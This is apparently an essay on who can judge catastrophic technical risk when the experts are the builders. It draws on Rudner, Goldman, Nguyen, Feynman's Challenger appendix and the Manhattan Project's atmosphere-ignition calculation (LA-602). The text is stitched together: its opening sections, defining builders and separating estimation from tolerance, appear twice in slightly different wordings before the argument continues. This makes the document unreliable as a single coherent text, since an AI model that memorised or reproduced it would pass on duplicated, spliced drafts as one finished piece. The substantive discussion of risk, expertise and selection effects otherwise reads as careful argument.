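# Who can judge a catastrophic technical risk when the best-qualified judges are building the technology

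## Why it is hard to judge experts who build what they judge

A catastrophic technical risk is the chance that a technology will cause harm on a very large scale, for example if a reactor contaminates a region, a modified virus escapes from a laboratory, or an experiment starts a process that nobody can stop. Governments and the public rely on experts to estimate that chance. When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it in detail are developing it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, had to work out for themselves whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Companies that develop advanced AI now assess the dangers of their own models, alongside a small number of outside evaluators.

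In this section, "builders" are the people and organisations that develop a technology, and a "self-assessment" is a judgement they make about its risk. An outside evaluator assesses the risk without working for the builder or owning a stake in it.

Experts who build a technology acquire their knowledge of its dangers and their stake in it through the same work. An engineer learns how turbine blades crack by running engines until the blades crack, and someone who has never done this may not even know which questions to ask. But running engines also takes years of a career and a great deal of someone's money, and in wartime the builders may believe that their country's survival depends on the result. By the time people know enough to judge the danger well, they usually have something to lose if the work has to stop. People who stay out of the work avoid that stake, but they mostly lack the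 knowledge too. Builders may still be right, and often are, but everyone else has to decide how much to trust them when they say the technology is safe.

### Estimating a danger, tolerating it, and going ahead

The question "is it safe?" combines three tasks. The first, estimating the probability of harm, is technical. The second, deciding what probability is acceptable, is a value judgement, because it depends on who would suffer, what they stand to gain and whether they agreed to the risk. The third, deciding whether to proceed, also depends on the alternatives, the consequences of delay, what rivals are doing and who has the authority to choose. Skill at the first task gives engineers no special standing on the other two. Two engineers can agree that a spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of killing its crew and still disagree about whether test pilots should fly it. They can also agree that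 the risk is acceptable for test pilots but cancel the flight because the mission isn't worth much.

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a reason to doubt that the work can be split cleanly, with the builders estimating the risk and the public doing the other two tasks. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain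 reaction, and whether they had thought of the question in that form at all.

Let p be the remaining chance that the technology is dangerous, L the loss from wrongly accepting that it is safe, and D the loss from wrongly rejecting that claim, mostly delay and forgone benefit. Accepting the claim is the better bet only when p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is below D/(D + L). If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the delay, p must be below 1 in 100. If it is a million times as bad, p must be below about one in a million. Technical work can reduce p, but it can't determine the ratio of L to D. Builders are badly placed to set that ratio for everyone, since the delay falls mainly on them and the catastrophe mainly on other people.

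Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report a hypothesis's probability and let others decide whether to accept it. He replied that reporting "the probability is p" already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. I find this reply stronger for some estimates than for others.

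## Why it is hard to judge experts who build what they judge

A catastrophic technical risk is the chance that a technology does harm on a very large scale, such as a reactor contaminating a region, a modified virus escaping from a laboratory, or an experiment starting a process that nobody can stop. Governments and the public rely on experts to estimate this chance, but most of the people who understand a new technology in detail are developing it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, had to work out for themselves whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Companies that develop advanced AI now assess the dangers of their own models, alongside a small number of outside evaluators.

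In this report, a technology's builders are the people and organisations that develop it, and a self-assessment is a judgement they make about its risk. An outside evaluator assesses the risk without working for a builder or owning a stake in one.

People who build a technology acquire their knowledge of its dangers and their stake in it through the same work. An engineer learns how turbine blades crack by running engines until the blades crack, and someone who has never done this may not know which questions to ask. But running engines also takes years of a career and a great deal of someone's money, and in wartime the builders may believe that their country's survival depends on the result. By the time people know enough to judge the danger well, they usually have something to lose if the answer is "stop". People who stay out have no such stake, but most of them also lack the knowledge.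 Builders are often right despite their stake, but everyone else who hears them say "it is safe" has to decide how much to trust that judgment.

### Estimating a danger, tolerating it, and going ahead

The question "is it safe?" combines three tasks. Estimating the probability of harm is technical work. Deciding what probability is acceptable is a judgement about values, because it depends on who would suffer, what they stand to gain and whether they agreed to the risk. Deciding whether to proceed also depends on things such as the alternatives, the consequences of delay, what a rival is doing and who has the authority to choose. Skill at the first task gives an expert no special authority on the other two. Two engineers can agree that a spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of killing its crew and still disagree about whether test pilots should fly it. They can also agree that the risk is acceptable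 for test pilots but cancel the flight because the mission isn't worth much.

Builders may not be able to estimate a risk and leave every other decision to the public, because estimating can itself involve a value judgment. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone would demand far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether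 they had even thought of the question in that form.

How much doubt is tolerable depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the remaining chance that the technology is dangerous, L the loss from wrongly accepting "it is safe", and D the loss from wrongly rejecting it, mostly delay and forgone benefit. Accepting is the better bet only when p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is below D/(D + L). If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the delay, p must be below 1 in 100. If it is a million times as bad, p must be below about one in a million. Technical work can estimate p but not the ratio of L to D. Builders are badly placed to judge that ratio for everyone, because they feel the delay keenly and other people would bear most of the catastrophe.

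Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report the probability and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. He replied that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. This reply has less force when a factory reports a defect rate after testing ten thousand buckles, because the data leave little to anyone's discretion. But someone estimating the chance of an event that has never happened has to choose which ways it could happen to include and when to stop looking for more, and their view of how bad an error would be can influence each choice.

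The philosopher Heather Douglas, who took up Rudner's argument half a century later, distinguished two roles that values can play in scientific judgment. They play an indirect role when they set how much evidence a scientist requires, as when a builder runs another year of tests because a mistake would kill thousands. They play a direct role when they serve as a reason to accept the claim itself, as when a builder concludes that the machine is safe because the programme cannot survive any other conclusion. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which role values played, since both builders end by saying that the evidence was sufficient.

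### What a layperson can go on

Laypeople who cannot check the physics can try to assess the physicists instead. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how novices could have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had in mind two rival experts within a wider field, but several of these kinds of evidence lose much of their value when everyone in the field is building the technology.

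Many statements in a technical dispute are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can still see how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first has more expertise, though Goldman warns that polished debaters can fake it. Among builders, there may be no public dispute. If an outside critic challenges a builder, the builder may have unpublished measurements that the critic lacks, so the critic can lose the argument for lack of data while being right about the danger.

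Agreement is a more complicated matter, and Goldman treats it with probabilities. Suppose expert X believes hypothesis H. The weight of this evidence is a likelihood ratio: the chance that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the chance that X would believe H if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies that ratio by another one:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

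When Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false, this second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, but the same holds if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided the percentage is the same in both cases. For Y's agreement to add weight, Y needs some chance of catching an error that X missed, for example by running a separate experiment or checking X's reasons for flaws. Builders who trained in the same laboratory and rely on the same data and computer models are less likely to catch one another's errors than their number suggests.

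In *When experts disagree*, Coady grants that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts holds in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow, and if they choose with any care, the existence of followers is some evidence about the leader. People who join a technical project also make a choice, and that choice is evidence too, though it may be hard to interpret.

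Appraisal by other experts has the same weakness as agreement among experts. Experts award credentials according to what they themselves regard as sound method and basic fact, so if builders train, examine and promote one another, a mistake they all share will go unnoticed at every stage.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap could be a selection effect rather than biased reasoning, if companies chose to study drugs they already expected to do well. A novice can lean towards a disinterested expert over an interested one, but not when every expert is building the technology. Goldman considered a bias shared by an entire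 discipline more serious than an individual's financial motive, partly because novices have trouble detecting it. He mentioned research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funds.

That leaves track records, which Goldman considered perhaps the novice's best source of evidence. Some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. Most people cannot calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore recognise an astronomer's expertise from repeated correct predictions without understanding the calculations. Predictions about catastrophe rarely build up this kind of record. If the event is rare, careful and careless forecasters who say it won't happen will both be right in most years. If the event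 ends civilisation, nobody will be able to use the failed prediction to choose a better expert next time.

### When only an expert can recognise an expert

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes the extreme form of this difficulty. He calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise its successes and failures, as when a mechanic gets a car to start. A field is subtle if people without training find it hard to tell its good work from its bad. A subtle field may still connect to an obvious one. Laypeople can't assess particle physics, but they can see that the reactors and bombs nuclear engineers build with it work. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where a person must already have expertise to find the experts.

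Nuclear engineering is Nguyen's example of a field that laypeople can test. A bomb that explodes is excellent evidence that its designers understand how to make bombs explode, but much weaker evidence that they would have noticed a rare and unwanted effect of the explosion. A layperson can therefore have good grounds for trusting builders about whether a technology will work and almost none for trusting them about how it might go catastrophically wrong. Judging rare dangers is closer to Nguyen's "islands", the fields that laypeople cannot test, than the field as a whole is. He calls near-islands "cognitive swamps". His example, taken from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could have checked in principle but found very hard to check in practice.

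People on an island can fall into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. They rely on other experts to correct them, but they choose those experts using their own judgement and have no independent way to detect its failures. People with roughly sound judgement will pick good advisers and improve, while people whose judgement is badly off will pick advisers who err in the same direction and become more confident. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. If a project's founders underrate a danger, they will tend to see others who underrate it as sensible, and will invite them to review the work. Nguyen adds that opponents on an island cannot settle a dispute by appealing to the experts, because they will disagree about who the experts are.

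He argues that outsiders are helpless only if they are complete novices, and most people who need advice already know something. Someone with partial knowledge can notice that a colleague keeps raising points that seem right on reflection, and infer that the colleague understands the subject better.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough understanding to discuss and question the work without being able to do it. A reactor inspector, for example, may be unable to design a core but still follow the designers' reasoning well enough to notice a missing step. Goldman's weaker sense of "expert" is close to interactional expertise. It describes someone who has extensive knowledge of the existing evidence and of what prominent researchers make of it, but who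 may still hold the wrong view on the main question. A person could become this kind of expert by reading, while Collins and Evans think interactional expertise comes from long conversation with practitioners.

If interactional expertise, which comes from talking with practitioners rather than doing their work, is enough to judge a danger, then there are many more possible judges than builders. It is probably enough for some dangers but not for others. An outsider can learn to ask why a calculation omits a certain reaction, but may never develop the feel for a malfunctioning machine that a technician gets from working on it. The outsider also needs the practitioners' cooperation, and may pick up their assumptions along with their vocabulary.

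### Who joins and who stays away

Even builders who reason honestly and report exactly what they think can mislead an outsider, because they are not a random sample of the people qualified to judge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each expert forms a view about whether a technology is safe before deciding whether to join the project, and has a 70 per cent chance of being right. An expert who judges it safe has a 50 per cent chance of joining, compared with 10 per cent for one who judges it dangerous.

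A large majority of builders can say that a technology is safe whether or not it is. Suppose 70 per cent of experts judge correctly whether a technology is safe, and that half of those who judge it safe join in building it, compared with a tenth of those who judge it dangerous. If it is dangerous, the builders are half of the 30 per cent who wrongly judge it safe and a tenth of the 70 per cent who judge it dangerous. These groups make up 15 and 7 per cent of all experts, so 15 of every 22 builders, or 68 per cent, say that the technology is safe. If it is safe, the same calculation gives 35 of every 38, or 92 per cent.

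When one builder answers "safe", the likelihood ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.68, or about 1.35. When an expert picked at random from the whole field gives the same answer, the ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.33. Starting from even odds, the builder's answer raises the probability of safety to 57 per cent, and the random expert's raises it to 70 per cent. A builder's answer of "danger" is stronger evidence than the random expert's answer, with a ratio of about 4, because so few people with that view work on the project.

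| Who is speaking | How strongly "safe" favours safety | How strongly "danger" favours danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expert picked at random | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Builder, when unworried people tend to join | 1.35 | 4.03 |
| Expert who stayed out of that project | 2.94 | 1.85 |
| Builder, when worried people tend to join | 4.03 | 1.35 |

The effect reverses when worried people are more likely to join. Someone may enter a field that looks dangerous to make it safer, or because they fear what a rival will do with the technology. If the two joining probabilities are swapped, a builder's alarm becomes the weak evidence and a builder's reassurance has a ratio of 4. Discounting whatever builders say is therefore too crude a rule. An outsider has to know whether worried people were more or less likely to join, and in a real field both kinds of people join, for reasons that change over time. Critics who stayed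 away are also a selected group, and in the original version of the example their warnings are weaker evidence than a random expert's.

Outsiders could recover some of the lost information from a record of who declined an offer or later resigned. In the example, 38 per cent of experts join a safe project and only 22 per cent join a dangerous one, so such a record would help a good deal in telling the two apart. A survey of current staff leaves those people out. The example does not cover how salary, friendship and years of effort affect people's views after they join.

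### The space shuttle's engineers and managers

Builders disagree among themselves about risk, though the discussion so far has treated them as if they agreed. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures, and the management of NASA, the American space agency, gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

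The estimates for the main engines alone follow rank less closely. Management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers, who presumably knew the engines best, gave an estimate closer to management's than to that of Marshall's engineers.

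Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test history. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. It seemed fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He saw no grounds for putting the risk to the whole mission any lower, even before adding the problems engineers knew about but had not solved.

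Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that communication between them and their engineers had failed almost completely. Either way, an outsider who asked NASA for a risk estimate would have received the figure from managers, the people furthest from the hardware.

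Past success also misled people. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and officials treated the erosion as acceptable because those flights had returned safely. In one case a seal had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a warning. The flight record also gave very little support to management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. That had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100 and was nearly certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured management's figure by a ratio of only about 1.3. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had flown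 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68.

Feynman found one part of NASA that checked itself well. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software, took an adversarial attitude to the programmers, and treated any error it found as very serious. Its members had access and knowledge because they belonged to the programme, and their job was to find faults. Management had recently suggested cutting back the tests as an unnecessary expense.

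In his recommendations, he separated estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it. He thought that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and he objected to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner. He believed NASA owed the public honest figures so that citizens could decide how to spend their money. He also wanted the agency to propose only launch schedules it could realistically meet, and to accept the outcome if the government then refused to pay for them.

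## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere? The builders' own calculation, 1942 to 1946

Feynman could estimate how often shuttle engines would fail because they had run for 250,000 seconds. The physicists planning the first atomic bomb had to judge a danger with no test history. A nuclear explosion would heat the surrounding air to temperatures never before reached on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who was already thinking about much larger bombs, asked whether the nitrogen in that air might start to fuse. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, releases energy. If each fusion heated the neighbouring nitrogen enough to make it fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. Almost everyone who was able to answer Teller's question and allowed to hear it worked for the project.

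### Who asked, who checked and who heard about it

Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley in July 1942. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber. They discussed whether a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, could ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. That idea eventually led to the hydrogen bomb, and it also prompted Teller's question about the atmosphere, because anything hot enough to ignite deuterium might ignite other things.

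Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe told the story. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react. He found it "incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuaded Teller, then Oppenheimer when he returned. In the version told by John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish".

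Compton was on holiday at a lake in Michigan, so Oppenheimer took a train to see him. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, writes that Oppenheimer left from Los Alamos in July 1943, while Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, have him leaving Berkeley in the summer of 1942. The evidence for 1942 is much stronger. Bethe confirmed that year when Horgan asked him, and Oppenheimer's written summary of the Berkeley meeting is dated 20 August 1942. Los Alamos was already running by July 1943, and Bethe had resolved the problem a year before. Ball's own chronology also fits 1942 better, because he puts the bombing of Hiroshima three years after the scare.

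At Los Alamos, Teller later asked Konopinski to treat the problem in more detail. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the result in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). People now cite this report as the safety check, but they finished it in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, which is plausible given how short his own argument seems to have been.

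### What Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses energy. The three physicists compared those two rates across a range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

They feared the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei most, because the oxygen, carbon and rare gases in air are much more stable. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways. The most energetic gives off a gamma ray, but it happens rarely, and the gamma ray would carry its energy out of the hot region. The next most energetic produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They assumed that every reaction released that much energy.

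They also considered hydrogen, in case an explosion over the ocean raised large clouds of steam, and the possibility that fragments from one fusion would react with more nitrogen. In laboratory measurements, the probability of neutrons and alpha particles reacting with nitrogen was at most about a sixteenth of the value they assumed for nitrogen reacting with nitrogen, so these extra reactions could add little.

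Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, in units called barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, and supposed that every hit caused a reaction. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

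gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. They did the sum twice. In one version σ stayed at 2 barns even for slow nuclei, which electrical repulsion would normally keep apart. In the other it fell away at low energies according to a formula by the physicist George Gamow for the chance that a nucleus tunnels through the repulsion.

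The energy is lost through electrons, which at these temperatures have broken free of their atoms. The hot nuclei pass energy to them in collisions, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without heating anything nearby. Electrons radiate so fast that they stay cooler than the nuclei. The three calculated the electron temperature by setting the rate at which electrons receive energy equal to the rate at which they radiate it, then used that temperature to calculate the loss. They again chose an assumption that made ignition look more likely, namely that all the fusion energy goes to the nuclei first.

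The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, by a factor of thousands in relatively cool air. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. (Nuclear physicists quote temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is a little over 100 billion degrees.) At that temperature, with a cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV a second by the formula, and radiation removes at least 1.6 times as much. They called the shrinking ratio "disquieting". The margin is that thin only at temperatures far above those in real explosions. The air around a bomb reaches only a few million degrees, as Wiescher and Langanke point out.

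Even heating a small pocket of air to 10 MeV wouldn't be enough, because the alpha particles would fly out of it before sharing their energy. The three estimated that these particles travel about 57 metres, so a bomb would have to heat a whole sphere of at least that radius. By their figures, this would require fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1 per cent would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

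This part of the argument is weaker if the two nitrogen nuclei rearrange themselves into carbon and oxygen, which is the reaction Bethe remembered Teller asking about. These fragments carry more electric charge than an alpha particle and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of 7 metres might be enough. Its volume is about 540 times smaller, and the energy needed to heat it drops to about 50 megatons of TNT, the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. All of that energy would have to heat the air in that sphere, which is hardly realistic. Even so, the size of the sphere rules out ignition by an ordinary fission bomb much more convincingly than ignition by an enormous hydrogen bomb. For the hydrogen bomb, the case depends on the comparison of rates. By that comparison, the carbon and oxygen reaction is less dangerous than the one the authors assumed, because it releases less energy.

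They also identified another way a fire would lose energy. X-rays escape directly from a small ball of hot air, but in a large one they collide with fast electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them, which is called the inverse Compton effect. A spreading fire would therefore lose energy faster as it grew, and they expected this to quench it within a distance small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They concluded in their abstract that even a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction in air.

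They were more guarded on their last page. They allowed that some "less simple mode of burning" might still maintain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They wrote that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could propagate, but that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

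### What the bound covers

LA-602 is a bounding argument, a calculation that makes every doubtful assumption in the dangerous direction and shows that the danger still does not arise. Nobody needs to know the true cross section, only that it can't exceed 2 barns. If it were half a barn, the safety factor would be 6.4 instead of 1.6. The authors also deliberately left out several known effects that would leave less of a bomb's energy available for a reaction in the air.

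In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure how nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the work, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured fusion probability was smaller than the geometric one Teller and his colleagues had assumed. This made ignition look less likely, as expected if their assumption was a sound upper bound.

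A bound accounts only for the uncertainties its authors thought to include. The figure of 2 barns allowed for their uncertainty about the cross section, but nothing in the calculation allowed for a way of burning they hadn't imagined, which is presumably why they mentioned the possibility on the last page. The figure of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates, so it can't be read as odds. Turning it into a probability would require estimating how likely they were to have got one of the rates wrong by more than 60 per cent, or to have overlooked a process altogether. Writers on particle colliders later worked out a formula for this problem of argument error.

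The worry continued after 1946, and Wiescher and Langanke describe it as a concern throughout the nuclear test programme. Fission bombs grew to at least ten times the yield of Trinity. Underwater tests involved material that was denser than air and contained more hydrogen, and scientists considered whether the oxygen in seawater might fuse. Hydrogen bombs then raised the energy release by a factor of up to a thousand. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded its 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic without igniting the air or the sea.

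### "Three in a million" and "simply impossible"

The public heard very little about this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Compton told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Buck, he also gave her a number, but later writers disagree about what it was. In Ball's version, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of vaporising the Earth was below three in a million, and the calculations came out under that limit. In Horgan's version, he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Ball's figure is about nine times Horgan's, and it is a limit Compton set rather than an estimate of the risk.

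In November 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley retold Buck's story in *The Ultimate Catastrophe*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article prompted an exchange of letters, and Bethe replied at length in 1976. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. Bethe agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for avoiding one.

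| Who and when | What they claimed | How the claim reaches us |
|---|---|---|
| Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946 | It is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but more work is highly desirable | Their own report |
| David Hawkins, the project's official historian, 1947 | Energy loss exceeds production at any temperature, so ignition is impossible | His technical history, quoted in Nautilus |
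| Compton, 1959 | The limit was three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower | Buck's interview |
| Bethe, 1976 | Ignition is "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" | His own reply to Dudley |
| Bethe, 1991 | At Trinity the possibility never occurred to him | Transcript of the interview with Horgan |

Bethe and Compton could both have been right if they were answering different questions. A fire either can or cannot spread through nitrogen, depending on whether it loses more energy than it gains, and chance plays no part. How confident someone should be about the answer depends on the evidence they have seen. Bethe had done the calculation himself. By his account, Compton never saw it or Konopinski's better one. A person in Compton's position could sensibly give a small probability to something that was impossible, just as someone who hasn't calculated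 the millionth digit of pi can give odds on it.

This reconciles the two men but does little to support the number. LA-602 contains a ratio of rates and no probability, and no surviving account describes a calculation that could produce a figure in the millionths. It is also a little too neat that a risk nobody knew how to quantify came out just below the limit. Ball has doubts about the interview too, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Perhaps Compton named three in a million as the most he would tolerate and remembered hearing that the true risk was lower, and Buck combined the two, but this is a guess.

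Taken as a limit, this second-hand figure is the closest thing to an answer to Rudner's question about what probability the project's scientists had demanded. Under the D/(D + L) rule for a tolerable risk, a limit of three in a million implies that the end of the world (L) is about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb (D). Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Someone who would rather live under the Nazis than run the risk should have set a much lower limit.

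Bethe's certainty also deserves scrutiny. In 1942 he had no measurements of the nitrogen reaction, and Wiescher and Langanke think that without them nobody could call ignition impossible. He also told Horgan that the group had misjudged a closely related question that summer. They thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and later found that it was very difficult. Correcting this mistake made the air look safer, but the mistake shows how wrong some of the world's best fusion theorists could be about ignition. Bethe's most certain recorded statements date from 1976 and later, after decades of measurements and hundreds of nuclear tests.

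Readers of the *Bulletin* may not have been able to check Bethe's 1976 claim. Ball writes that the government declassified LA-602 in 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. If 1979 is right, Bethe was asking the public to trust a calculation it could not see. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published *Necessary Conditions for the Initiation and Propagation of Nuclear-Detonation Waves in Plane Atmospheres* in the *Physical Review*. They worked out the general conditions under which a nuclear detonation can travel arbitrarily far through a layer of gas or liquid, and found that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could meet them under any circumstances. Any physicist could now check the argument for mistakes. But Weaver and Wood worked at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, so this check also came from people who built bombs.

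### Why the builders got it right

The physics was mostly settled, and nobody had developed it with a bomb in mind. To understand stars, Gamow and Teller had worked out in 1938 how to average fusion rates over the speeds of hot nuclei, and Bethe had used the same approach for the Sun. The new part was applying the method to nitrogen in air. The one large unknown was the cross section, and the size of the nucleus set an upper limit on it. Most technical risks have no limit of this kind. NASA's engineers, for example, had no formula for how much hot gas could erode a rubber seal at most.

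It also helped that Bethe doubted Teller's idea and had the skill to test it. In a 1982 interview he said he had disbelieved it from the first minute, and that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered going to Michigan. An expert who dismisses an alarm that quickly could easily be a danger himself, but Teller's alarm was specific enough to refute with a calculation, and Bethe did the calculation.

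Teller then co-authored the longer refutation. Reassurance from someone who raised the alarm is usually more convincing than reassurance from someone who was never worried. Teller's is somewhat less convincing than it would otherwise be, because he was also the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and a finding that the air could burn would have ended work on it. His fear and his enthusiasm both came from the belief that fusion might be easy to start.

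The physicists' personal stake also differed from that of most builders. An atmospheric fire would have killed them and their families along with everyone else, so they had a selfish reason to get the answer right. But they also had a reason to want the answer to be "safe", because they believed they were in a race with Germany.

### What was missing, and the episode as a warning

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the team with taking Teller's question seriously, which he thinks some groups of scientists would not have done. But he objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculations got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. He adds that the scientists wanted a weapon for their country and could easily have reasoned towards the answer they needed. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists,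 had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough.

According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations, though he was the official Oppenheimer went to and supposedly the one who set the limit. Even if Compton had a standard for how sure they needed to be, he had to take the word of people who understood the argument but had no agreed standard of their own.

Refusing to build the bomb would not have removed the danger either. Ord notes that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could also have burned the atmosphere. In Germany, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg, who led the German physicists, whether they could keep a nuclear reaction under control "with absolute certainty". Speer was thinking of fission continuing without limit, not of burning nitrogen. He later wrote that Heisenberg gave no final answer, and that Hitler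 was not delighted with the idea of the Earth turning into a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about it.

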